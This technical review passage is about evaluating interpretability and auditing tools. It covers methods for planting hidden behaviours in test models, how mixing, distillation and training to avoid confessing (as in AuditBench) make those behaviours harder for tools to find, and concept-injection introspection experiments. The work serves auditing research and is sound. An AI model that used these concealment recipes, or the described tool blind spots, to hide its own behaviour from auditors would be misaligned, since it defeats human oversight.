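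The omission is more worrying for safety work because the results would not reveal it. The web-trained SAE in the refusal study had no good feature for refusal, so a benchmark built from its labels would probably have left refusal out. Taking concepts from existing labelled datasets avoids this dependence on one method, but it brings back the problem that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. *AXBENCH* also gives supervised methods some advantage, because the same language model writes the positive examples for training and testing. The score of 0.914 for word counts suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of these concepts.

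### Drawing up a list before the test

It is safest to write the list before seeing any readouts, and the concepts should come from the question under study. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a method for describing neurons in a code-writing model, requires an inventory of named constructs fixed outside the model. The method cannot discover concepts outside that inventory, and it allows for the possibility that a neuron matching nothing on the list carries something else. A tool that would otherwise always return a best match should also be able to return "none of these". Researchers who need to explore first can do so on one set of prompts and test the resulting list on another.

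The list should include concepts that ought to be absent. An auditor looking for "deception" in a model that is summarizing weather reports could add "volcano", "wedding" and a hundred other unlikely words that are about as common as "deception". If "deception" scores 0.30 and the unlikely words reach 0.28, the score is weak evidence of deception. The absent concepts should go through the same selection as the candidates. If the auditor picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, the highest-scoring of 100 unlikely words is a fairer comparison than the average of those words.

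The list should also include near neighbours of each concept, such as "fiction" and "exam" alongside "test". These help only if the score can tell a good label from one that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) offers a way to check this, using a neuron that fits its concept well. In one test, the researcher removes some of the concept's labels at random. In a separate test, the researcher adds the label to random other inputs. The score should drop in both tests. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the 100 dog pictures in a set of 10,000. Removing half the dog labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but accuracy only from 100 to 99.5 percent, so accuracy would hardly distinguish "dog" from a label that covers half the dogs.

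Finally, researchers should report results for each concept, including the ones that failed. A detector that scores 0.70 on each of ten concepts has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on four and 0.5 on six, but the second is far more useful for auditing those four concepts and useless for the other six.

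## Choosing how to train a test model with a planted behaviour

A labelled dataset can show whether a probe works on particular responses, but it can't show whether a tool would uncover a hidden behaviour in a whole model. To test that, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a planted behaviour. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can check whether the tool's report is correct.

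The essay *on model organisms 1* distinguishes between studying a production model, studying the effects of an intervention, and studying a model with a specific property. An odd side effect of training is a finding in a study of what that training does, but it contaminates a test of a tool, because the tool may detect the side effect rather than the planted behaviour and miss that behaviour in a model that acquired it another way.

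### Ways to plant a behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants a model that brings up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. She has several options:

| Recipe | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | Conversations in which the assistant mentions submarines |
| Synthetic documents | Invented news articles or advertisements that convey the behaviour indirectly |
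| DPO | Pairs of answers, where the preferred one mentions submarines and the rejected one doesn't |
| Mixing | Any of the above, plus unrelated text |
| Integration | The developer's original post-training data, with a small share of it changed |
| Distillation | Answers written by a "teacher" model that already has the behaviour |

Transcripts and documents are used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of all the text it trains on. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the contrast between two answers to the same prompt. If c is the preferred answer, r the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model, then

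loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a constant. If two answers about baking a cake differ only in the oven temperature, most of what they share cancels in the bracket. SFT on the preferred answer would also teach the model its length, tone and layout.

The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.05, raising log π(c) by 10 and lowering log π(r) by 10 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. Lowering log π(c) by 10 and log π(r) by 30 gives the same reduction but makes the preferred answer about 22,000 times less likely. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) encountered this problem in *How to Train Your Model Organism* when they planted biases in a medical question-answering model. Under plain DPO, 43 percent of the responses for one bias contained no readable answer. Adding a term that rewards the preferred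 answer's probability cut that to 0.5 percent and raised the average rate of the planted behaviour from 17 to 63 percent.

Integration and distillation are meant to plant a behaviour in a way that is closer to how it might arise by accident. Integration changes or adds perhaps one or two percent of a large preference dataset and reruns the whole preference-training stage. In distillation, a teacher model that already has the behaviour answers ordinary prompts, and a fresh student model trains on the answers. The student never sees the text that gave the teacher its behaviour.

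### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Training on a single topic can leave a mark that has little to do with how the model behaves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found it by model diffing, which compares a model's activations with those of another version of the model. Their method has four steps:

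1. Run the model from before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the first model's activation from the second's at each of the first five token positions.
3. Average the differences over all the samples, separately for each position.
4. Turn each average into words.

In symbols, the average difference at position j is

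δ̄(j) = average over texts of [ h_tuned(j) − h_before(j) ]

Both models read the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of what they represent about that text. If the differences on three texts are (0.3, 0.5, 0), (−0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, −0.2), their average is (0, 0.5, 0), which is the part that fine-tuning added regardless of the text's topic.

For the fourth step, the researchers used the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the vector δ̄ into a prompt that repeats words in a simple pattern and records which word the model produces next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations while it wrote. When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,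 it promoted high-growth stocks.

The tests covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. For each combination of organism type and underlying model, an average of 20 to 80 percent of the top Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the training.

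The researchers then gave the readouts to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent could also send the models a limited number of prompts. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, an answer that named only the topic, such as cake baking, got a 2, and higher grades required specific false facts.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
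|---|---|---|---|
| With the readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never talked to the model did twice as well as one that could ask it fifty questions. But most of this success came from naming the broad topic, and fewer than a third of the models got a score of 4. The secret-word models were an exception because they openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game, and agents without readouts did very well on them.

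For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers also used the pretrained model, from before any chat training, as the reference. The difference then included everything chat training had changed, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace by itself. A tool may therefore pass a test on narrowly trained models by detecting a signal that a widely used model wouldn't contain.

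### Why the trace forms and what dilutes it

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" regardless of the input.

They tested this with an ablation in which the baseline is the other model's activation. At every position, they removed the fine-tuned model's component along δ̄ and put in the component from the model before fine-tuning:

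h_new = P·h_before + (I − P)·h_tuned

Here P projects a vector onto the direction of δ̄, and I is the identity matrix. If the explanation is right, the swap should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text got better in the Qwen and Llama models. They got slightly worse in the Gemma model, but swapping along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is little evidence for or against the explanation.

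The obvious remedy is to use training examples that don't all share a topic. The researchers kept the same 40,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring that the model still learns the behaviour.

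That condition is hard to meet. At one part in ten, the trace in the Llama model fell to the level of the untrained model, but the model's belief in the false facts weakened too. The other two models had the same problem, but milder. Some of the apparent hiding may therefore be weaker learning, and telling them apart requires comparing models that show the behaviour equally often.

### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour rates

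*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares seven recipes for planting a behaviour in a model. Three recipes use transcripts, documents or ordinary DPO, three more add an equal amount of unrelated data to each of those, and the seventh is integrated DPO. The study used every recipe to plant each of three harmless behaviours in two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which made 42 models. The behaviours were eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and the habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Repeating the cake models with two other orderings of the data added 14 models, and regenerating the data for five of the submarine models brought the total to 61.

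They also trained 96 students by distillation. Each student and its teacher came from different base models, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, as the cat-loving model did from numbers.

The central control is *behaviour-rate matching*. The researchers measured the share of responses that show the behaviour on prompts that should trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the recipes agreed. These are the rates for OLMo on 435 held-out prompts, in percent:

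| Behaviour | Without planting | Across the recipes |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3 | 23 to 31 |
| Italian food | 3 | 9 to 15 |
| Submarines | 21 | 75 to 81 |

Most recipes ended up within six percentage points of integrated DPO. That is a close match for submarines but a loose one for Italian food, where the rates ranged from 9.2 to 14.5 percent. Subtracting the 3 percent that appears without planting leaves 6.2 and 11.5 percentage points, so the strongest recipe planted almost twice as much of the behaviour as the weakest.

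Two further checks rule out easier explanations. The trained models in the main results showed the behaviour in at most 1 percent of their responses to unrelated prompts. A language model that read ordinary samples of their writing could rarely guess the behaviour. It guessed fairly well for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers excluded those models, their Gemma counterparts and the students of both from the main results.

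They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the difference between each model and its checkpoint from before the DPO stage. For the oracle test, they recorded activations on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. An investigator model that wasn't told the behaviour read the oracle's descriptions and made 240 guesses per model. The steering test used a similar blind investigator. For the two lenses, a judge told what the behaviour was marked the relevant tokens among the top 100, and the score was the total probability of those relevant tokens.

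The researchers measured the noise floor by applying each behaviour's judge to models with a different behaviour. The submarine judge accepted none of the oracle guesses about Italian-food models at one layer and up to 6.4 percent at the other, mostly because of a single prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. A noise floor also shows when a tool isn't measuring anything useful. Sparse autoencoder features scored above their noise floor on only one of twelve models, so the researchers dropped them from the main comparison.

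### How much the recipe changes the score

The submarine models based on OLMo show that interpretability tools can give different results on models with matched behaviour rates. The table gives the models' logit-lens scores at the last two layers. A score of 1 would mean that relevant tokens have all the probability.

| Recipe | Behaviour rate | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
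| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the model trained on unmixed transcripts scores 20 times as high as the integrated model, even though the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the transcript model has the lowest score of the five. A benchmark with only one recipe and one layer could make the logit lens look excellent or useless, depending on which ones it used.

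The scores also depend on having a reference model. When the researchers applied the lens to the fine-tuned models alone, the highest last-layer score in this group dropped from 0.687 to about 0.00001. On the Italian-food models, the accuracy of activation oracles varied widely between recipes with a reference model but was about the same for every recipe without one. Auditors often have no suitable earlier version of a model, so results that depend on diffing may not help them.

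Integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in every family, with both base models. Otherwise, no recipe was consistently easy or hard for the tools. Rankings changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model.

Distillation lowered the scores further. Activation oracles led to the right answer 16.3 percent of the time for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1 percent for directly trained models. Here is how the average depends on the teacher:

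| Model | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of ordinary DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |
| Integrated DPO models themselves | 10.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models keep traces of the unnatural text they trained on, and that students don't inherit these traces because they learn only from the teacher's ordinary answers. This fits the low scores for students of DPO teachers. However, students whose teachers only had the behaviour described in their prompt were among the easiest to interpret. The comparison is imperfect, since some of those students showed the behaviour in the wrong contexts or revealed it in ordinary answers, but it suggests that distillation alone doesn't hide a behaviour.

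Low scores don't make these students realistic either. Choosing models because tools fail on them would bias a benchmark as much as choosing models because tools succeed. The best argument for students is that training a post-hoc DPO teacher and its student takes far less computation than rerunning a post-training stage, and adds a case that tools should eventually handle if there is a real signal to find.

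The source of the training data affects the scores too. For most of the submarine models, the researchers took existing preference data and rewrote the preferred answers to mention submarines. When they had a language model generate both the prompts and the answers, the models showed the behaviour at similar rates, but steering and the logit lens generally found less. Nobody has yet identified which property of the text is responsible.

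Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, which is evidence that the gaps between recipes aren't just due to chance. But the researchers ran this check only on the cake models, which were already hard to read. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so the submarine models would have given a stricter test.

### Does unrelated data hide a behaviour?

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of activation oracles on OLMo, adding an equal share of unrelated data lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Logit lens scores tended moderately to be lower for mixed models. Among the students, mixing lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had trained on transcripts but raised it by 9.8 points when the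 teacher had trained on documents.

Minder and colleagues did see a clear drop, with a tenth as much unrelated data, perhaps because the two experiments held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the planted documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate fixed, so some mixed models needed much more training to reach it. The mixed DPO cake model on OLMo was trained on about 6,750 examples of the false facts, compared with about 2,700 for the unmixed one. That extra training could easily restore a trace that dilution had weakened.

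Adding unrelated data to a fixed recipe probably makes the behaviour harder to find, but partly by making it weaker. When models show the behaviour equally often, the added data can make it either harder or easier to find. Neither result is enough to predict the effect in other set-ups, because the studies used different tools and training data, and Szablewski and colleagues later found that about 36 percent of one dataset they used for mixing was duplicates.

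Wang and colleagues also object to mixing because the added text itself changes the model in detectable ways. They planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. In all six comparisons, adding general chat data made the model's step-by-step reasoning on maths problems easier to tell from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of the reasoning used bullet points, up from 1.5 percent in the original. Another dataset made the reasoning terse and reduced the use of "we" from 29 to 12 percent. Models trained only on the chat data changed about as much.

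Their unmixed models also had almost no trace of the kind that mixing is meant to remove, because they were trained on the letter of a multiple-choice answer rather than on long documents about one subject. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. Mixing raised medical accuracy in four of their six comparisons, which is one such reason. In the models trained by SFT to have the gender bias, accuracy rose from 79 to 96 percent of the original model's.

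A researcher can follow both recommendations by first checking a model trained without unrelated data for a readable trace, then adding unrelated data only if she finds one. If the data's style is the problem, she could use the original model's answers to unrelated prompts, which should add variety without introducing a foreign style. None of the three studies tested this directly.

### How damage affects what a tool can read

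Models that show a planted behaviour equally often can still differ in general ability. Wang and colleagues show this with two of the Lottery's cake models, one of which answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, argues for more natural model organisms. Wang and colleagues cite it for the finding that many released model organisms have lost some ability to follow instructions.

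They propose four measures of damage besides the behaviour rate. Each compares the organism with the model it came from, and a score of 1 means no detectable change.

| Measure | What researchers record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | Organism ÷ original, at most 1 |
| Chat quality | A judge's ratings on the MT-Bench questions | Organism ÷ original, at most 1 |
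| Natural reasoning | How often (d) a judge can tell which model wrote a maths solution | 2(1 − d), at most 1 |
| Natural activations | The share (d) of Patchscope tokens that reveal the training objective | 1 − d |

The reasoning score is 1 when a judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 when the judge is right 75 percent of the time. The researchers also check that the planted behaviour disappears when the trigger is removed, because a model that chooses low doses for every patient has not learned a bias about Asian patients.

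They first applied the measures to 80 models from Pando, an existing suite in which each model follows a hidden rule for recommending car purchases. The released models, which had been trained by SFT to answer only yes or no, scored 0.86 on chat quality and 0.47 on natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO on the same rules recovered much of the loss. In the medical models, DPO preserved 10 to 17 points more medical accuracy than SFT on the normalized scale. DPO implicitly penalizes moving far from the starting model, but adding a similar penalty to SFT didn't close the gap.

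Some tools' results are related to how damaged the model is. Across 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models, the less damaged ones tended to be easier to read with the logit lens. The logit-lens score had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU accuracy, +0.61 with chat quality and +0.58 with natural reasoning.

This is likely because heavy-handed training, though it should leave more evidence of the planted behaviour, also causes unrelated changes that can obscure it. Suppose the activation difference gives "submarine" a logit of 4 and 1,000 other tokens a logit of 0. The softmax then gives "submarine" a probability of 5.2 percent. If damage from training raises the logits of five of the other tokens to 6, the probability of "submarine" drops to 1.8 percent, although its own logit hasn't changed. Damage may also disturb the agreement between layers that the logit lens relies on.

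The correlation alone can't establish this, because the 19 models differ in recipe and behaviour, and either could affect both knowledge and readability. The Pando models give a cleaner comparison, because each retrained model has the same rule as its original. An agent using the logit lens improved most at identifying the rule in the retrained models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. The four damage measures explained 25 percent of the variation in the agent's improvement beyond what the rule's complexity explained. Of the nine methods tested, only one other had a statistically significant relationship, and it did not hold up when single models were left out.

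In the medical models, less damage didn't always make a behaviour easier to read. Among the 163 with a properly installed bias, the correlation between chat quality and the share of relevant Jacobian-lens tokens was +0.29 for the race bias, −0.40 for the gender bias and −0.49 for the age bias. Training can leave a readable trace of its topic, which helps a tool, and general disorder, which hinders it. The direction of the correlation may depend on which effect is stronger, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

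### Moving the weights part of the way back

Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to undo some of the damage after training, by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

With q = 0.8, a weight that training moved from 2.0 to 3.0 becomes 2.8. In a model with the age bias, the biased answer appeared on 72 percent of trigger questions at q = 1 and about 75 percent at q = 0.8. The rate fell below the required 60 percent only when q was 0.6 or less. As q was lowered across its whole range, medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original and natural reasoning from 0.91 to 1.

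The behaviour probably survives because the model picks whichever option scores highest. If the biased option leads by a wide margin, it still leads after the change is shrunk by a fifth, while smaller side effects fade. Behaviours that depend on a narrow margin would disappear sooner.

Merging modestly raised the DPO models' mean score across all five measures, including medical accuracy, from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. These averages cover only the models that kept their bias. Merging takes little effort, so it is still worth trying, but a researcher has to measure the behaviour rate again afterwards.

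### Training a model not to confess

Auditors also need test models that don't just admit to the behaviour. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them (transcripts or documents) and two ways of hiding them. To hide a behaviour, the researchers used an automated system to extract confessions and rewrote the responses to remove them. They then trained the model either by SFT on the rewritten responses or by Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the confessions as the bad ones. The KTO models confessed less than the SFT models.

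An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. Its average success rate across the tools was 51.3 percent on the models trained on documents and then with SFT, but 22.2 percent on those trained on transcripts and then with KTO. White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped only on the easiest group. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with chatting alone.

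| Behaviour planted through | Confessions removed by | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | SFT | About 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

Someone who built only the first kind of model would conclude that these tools help auditors, the opposite of what the last kind suggests. But the variants differ in more than the named training method. The transcript recipe also mixed the demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary conversations. *AuditBench* didn't match behaviour rates across the variants. Its developers also tuned the tools on 12 of the models, all from the two SFT groups, which could explain part of the tools' advantage on those groups.

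Tools can lower an agent's success rate because the agent follows false leads. Steering toward honesty, for example, made models admit to faults they didn't have. In audits by Wang and colleagues, a steered model with the age bias mentioned lithium, a drug that appeared nowhere in the patient's description. In one run, the auditor spent its whole budget on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and no run with steering tested the patient's age. Without steering, the auditor had come close to finding the real bias.

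An auditor can also fail to use informative output from a tool. In *AuditBench*, an agent audited a model that cheats on coding tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A test therefore needs to score the tool's output and the auditor's conclusion separately.

### Building a suite of test models

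These results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Choose several behaviours.** Include some that appear all the time and some with a rare trigger, and write down the triggers before training.
2. **Plant each behaviour in several ways.** Transcripts, documents and DPO are affordable, and a student of a DPO teacher adds a difficult case. Integrate the behaviour into ordinary post-training if the original data are public. Produce the data for at least one recipe twice, from different sources.
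3. **Train controls without the behaviour.** Give them similar amounts of neutral data in the same format. A tool that reports a hidden behaviour in these models is reacting to the training itself.
4. **Match the behaviour rates.** Use held-out prompts and compare the increase over the original model, not just the final rate. Also measure how often the behaviour appears without its trigger. Training each recipe to two or three different rates would show how much a tool's score depends on the strength of the behaviour.
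5. **Measure the damage.** Test knowledge, chat quality, reasoning style and the trace on unrelated text. If a model has changed too much, try DPO or merging, then repeat the fourth step.
6. **Try the easy routes first.** Ask the model directly, and have someone who doesn't know the behaviour read ordinary samples. If that is enough to find it, the model can't show that a tool using activations adds anything.
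7. **Separate development from testing.** Tune the tools on some behaviours and recipes, and keep others for the final test.
8. **Report every recipe separately.** Give each score alongside its noise floor, and say whether the tool had a reference model.

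## Testing whether a model notices an injected concept

In a *concept injection* experiment, researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations while it reads and answers, then ask whether it notices an unusual thought and what the thought is about. The injection lasts for a single conversation, whereas a model organism's planted behaviour is stored in its weights. The model's answer depends on the concept, the reference words used to compute the vector, and how the developer trained the model.

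### The experiment and its scores

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the original experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one. On an injection trial, the activation h at one layer becomes

h′ = h + α·v

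where v is the concept's vector and α is the strength. The injection begins just before the question and continues while the model answers.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, score such experiments with three rates:

| Rate | Trials | The model has to |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | With an injection | Claim to detect a thought |
| False alarms | Without an injection | Claim to detect a thought |
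| Correct identification | With an injection | Claim to detect a thought and name the right concept |

The hit rate alone says little. Suppose two invented models each get 100 trials of both kinds:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 60 | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 |

The eager model has three times as many hits, but it claims to detect a thought just as often when there is none. Its 45 correct identifications don't show that it noticed the injected concept, because a strong "bread" vector makes a model likely to write "bread" whatever the question. The eager model resembles a real one, the base version of Gemma-3-27B, which had a hit rate of about 40 percent and a false alarm rate of 42 percent.

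Lindsey counts a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before it mentions the concept. Otherwise, the model could infer the injection from an odd word in its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

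The false alarm rate also depends on how the researcher asks. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models say which of ten positions had received an injection, or answer "none". With no injection, a small Llama model wrongly picked a position on 3 percent of prompts when the positions were labeled A to J in order, and on 87 percent when they were labeled with digits in shuffled order.

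Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Subtracting the false alarm rate doesn't correct for this bias, because false alarms are measured on trials without an injection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that the bias accounted for the whole rise in "yes" answers in the small models they studied. Researchers can test for it by injecting the same vectors and asking something unrelated, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey did this with 20 questions and saw no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1.

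Control questions that closely resemble the original question are a stricter test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked a large Qwen model under injection whether it detected the feeling of having hands, and at one setting it answered yes 29 percent of the time. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so the style of the question doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may explain a good part of the raw hit rate.

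Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it may have detected only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

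### Which words to subtract

To compute v, Lindsey records the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracts the average activation over 100 baseline words. The baseline words mostly name physical things, such as desks, bicycles and glaciers, so a vector for "justice" may also represent abstractness.

The baseline also affects how much injecting each vector changes the model's activations. Suppose a model represents a word with two numbers, one for how abstract it is and one for its particular meaning. "Justice" is at (4, 1), "hats" is at (0, 1), and the baseline average is at (0.5, 0). Subtracting the baseline gives (3.5, 1) for "justice" and (−0.5, 1) for "hats", so at the same injection strength the "justice" vector is more than three times as long. If the baseline is instead an average over abstract words at (4, 0), the vectors are (0, 1) and (−4, 1), and "hats"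 causes the larger change.

Longer concept vectors don't seem to be easier for a model to notice. Across 500 concepts in Gemma, Macar and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.15) between a vector's length and how often the model detected it. The vector's content could still matter, and studies build vectors differently. Zou and colleagues subtract an average over English vocabulary words, while Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, contrast "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything". Two studies that both inject "cats" may therefore be injecting rather different vectors. Recomputing one study's vectors with a second baseline, and injecting both versions into the same model, would show how much the choice of baseline affects detection.

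### Which concepts to inject

Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 on five categories of concepts, with 50 vectors each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success in every category. With only 50 words per category, one trial per word and a true success rate of 30 percent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the order of categories with similar scores is uncertain.

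Macar and colleagues report a different pattern in Gemma, which was best at detecting concrete, distinctive things such as garlic (100 percent) and trees (97 percent). It never detected irony or karma, but it also never detected some concrete things, such as pillows and mirrors. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lindsey's score requires the model to name the concept correctly and Macar and colleagues' detection rate doesn't. Still, a researcher who had tested Gemma only on abstract nouns might well have concluded that it could hardly detect injected concepts.

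The choice of words can greatly change the measured success rate. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63. Macar and colleagues split the list at a detection rate of 32 percent. In a later test with the same model, layer and strength, the upper group averaged 66 percent and the lower group 9 percent. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best on separate data. That is sensible for studying how the mechanism works, but their average accuracies of 44 to 66 percent therefore overstate how well the models would do on arbitrary words.

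Injecting random vectors tests whether the concept itself matters. Opus 4.1 noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed only 9 in 100. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a Qwen model that handles images reported 61 percent of concept injections and 9 percent of random ones. Detection therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

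But models can detect meaningless disturbances. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a model's activations on one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All eight models reached about 80 percent accuracy or more once the noise was strong enough. The researchers disturbed every layer rather than one, and asked models to locate the disturbance rather than say whether there was one.

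Noticing an injected concept is different from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on the large Qwen model. It reported an injection in up to 54 percent of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but its rate of correct identification never exceeded 14 percent. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses were not related to the injected concepts, as they should have been if the model had partly recognized them.

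### Fine-tuning on answers and on preferences

Lindsey found that base versions of Claude had fairly high false alarm rates and no net success, so something after pretraining seems to matter. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage responsible in OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. They also fine-tuned its SFT checkpoint on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changing one thing at a time. The scores are the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

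| Model | Score | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | Imitates given answers |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | Adds the developer's preference training |
| Standard DPO fine-tune | +14.4 | Raises preferred answers over rejected ones |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | Drops the comparison with the starting model |
| SFT on preferred answers | −13.5 | Imitates the better answers, ignoring the others |
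| Shuffled DPO | +0.6 | Lets a coin toss decide which answer to prefer |
| Reversed DPO | −21.8 | Prefers the rejected answers |

The SFT run shows that training on good answers is not enough. SFT still failed with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model (−15.6). The shuffled run used the same texts and loss as standard DPO, but without a consistent difference between better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues conclude that this contrast is the main cause.

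Shuffled DPO, which had no consistent preference to learn, still raised the score by 12.1 points from the SFT checkpoint, almost half of the 25.9-point increase from standard DPO. However, its final score was not clearly above zero.

The score depended less on the subject of the training data than on the method's settings. Macar and colleagues sorted the pairs into eight domains, including code, maths and safety. When they left out any one domain, the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on multilingual data alone gave +14.9, so the data doesn't have to include examples about the model's own thoughts. Raising the constant β in the DPO loss from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score to −0.3, so only some versions of DPO produce detection.

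### Does one direction explain the answers?

A simple explanation for detection could be that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes a model say yes. Macar and colleagues tested this on Gemma. They took the difference between the mean vector of the concepts it usually detected and the mean vector of those it usually missed, and split each concept vector into a component along that direction and a remainder. They then swapped one part at a time with the matching part from a concept in the other group. The table gives detection rates in percent.

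| Concepts | Unchanged | Component exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| Usually missed | 8.8 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

The direction explains only part of the gap between 66.1 and 8.8 percent detection, since exchanging either the component along it or the remainder covers roughly 40 to 50 percent of that gap. If the direction explained everything, exchanging the component would swap the two rates, and exchanging the remainder would do nothing. The bottom row, where detection rises from 9 to 33 percent, is the stronger evidence. A vector assembled from two concepts is unnatural, which alone might lower detection, but it's harder to see why that would raise it.

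The direction's share depends on how the researchers compute the direction. When they used ridge regression, exchanging the component lowered detection of the first group only from 65.3 to 49.6 percent, while exchanging the remainder lowered it to 31.6 percent.

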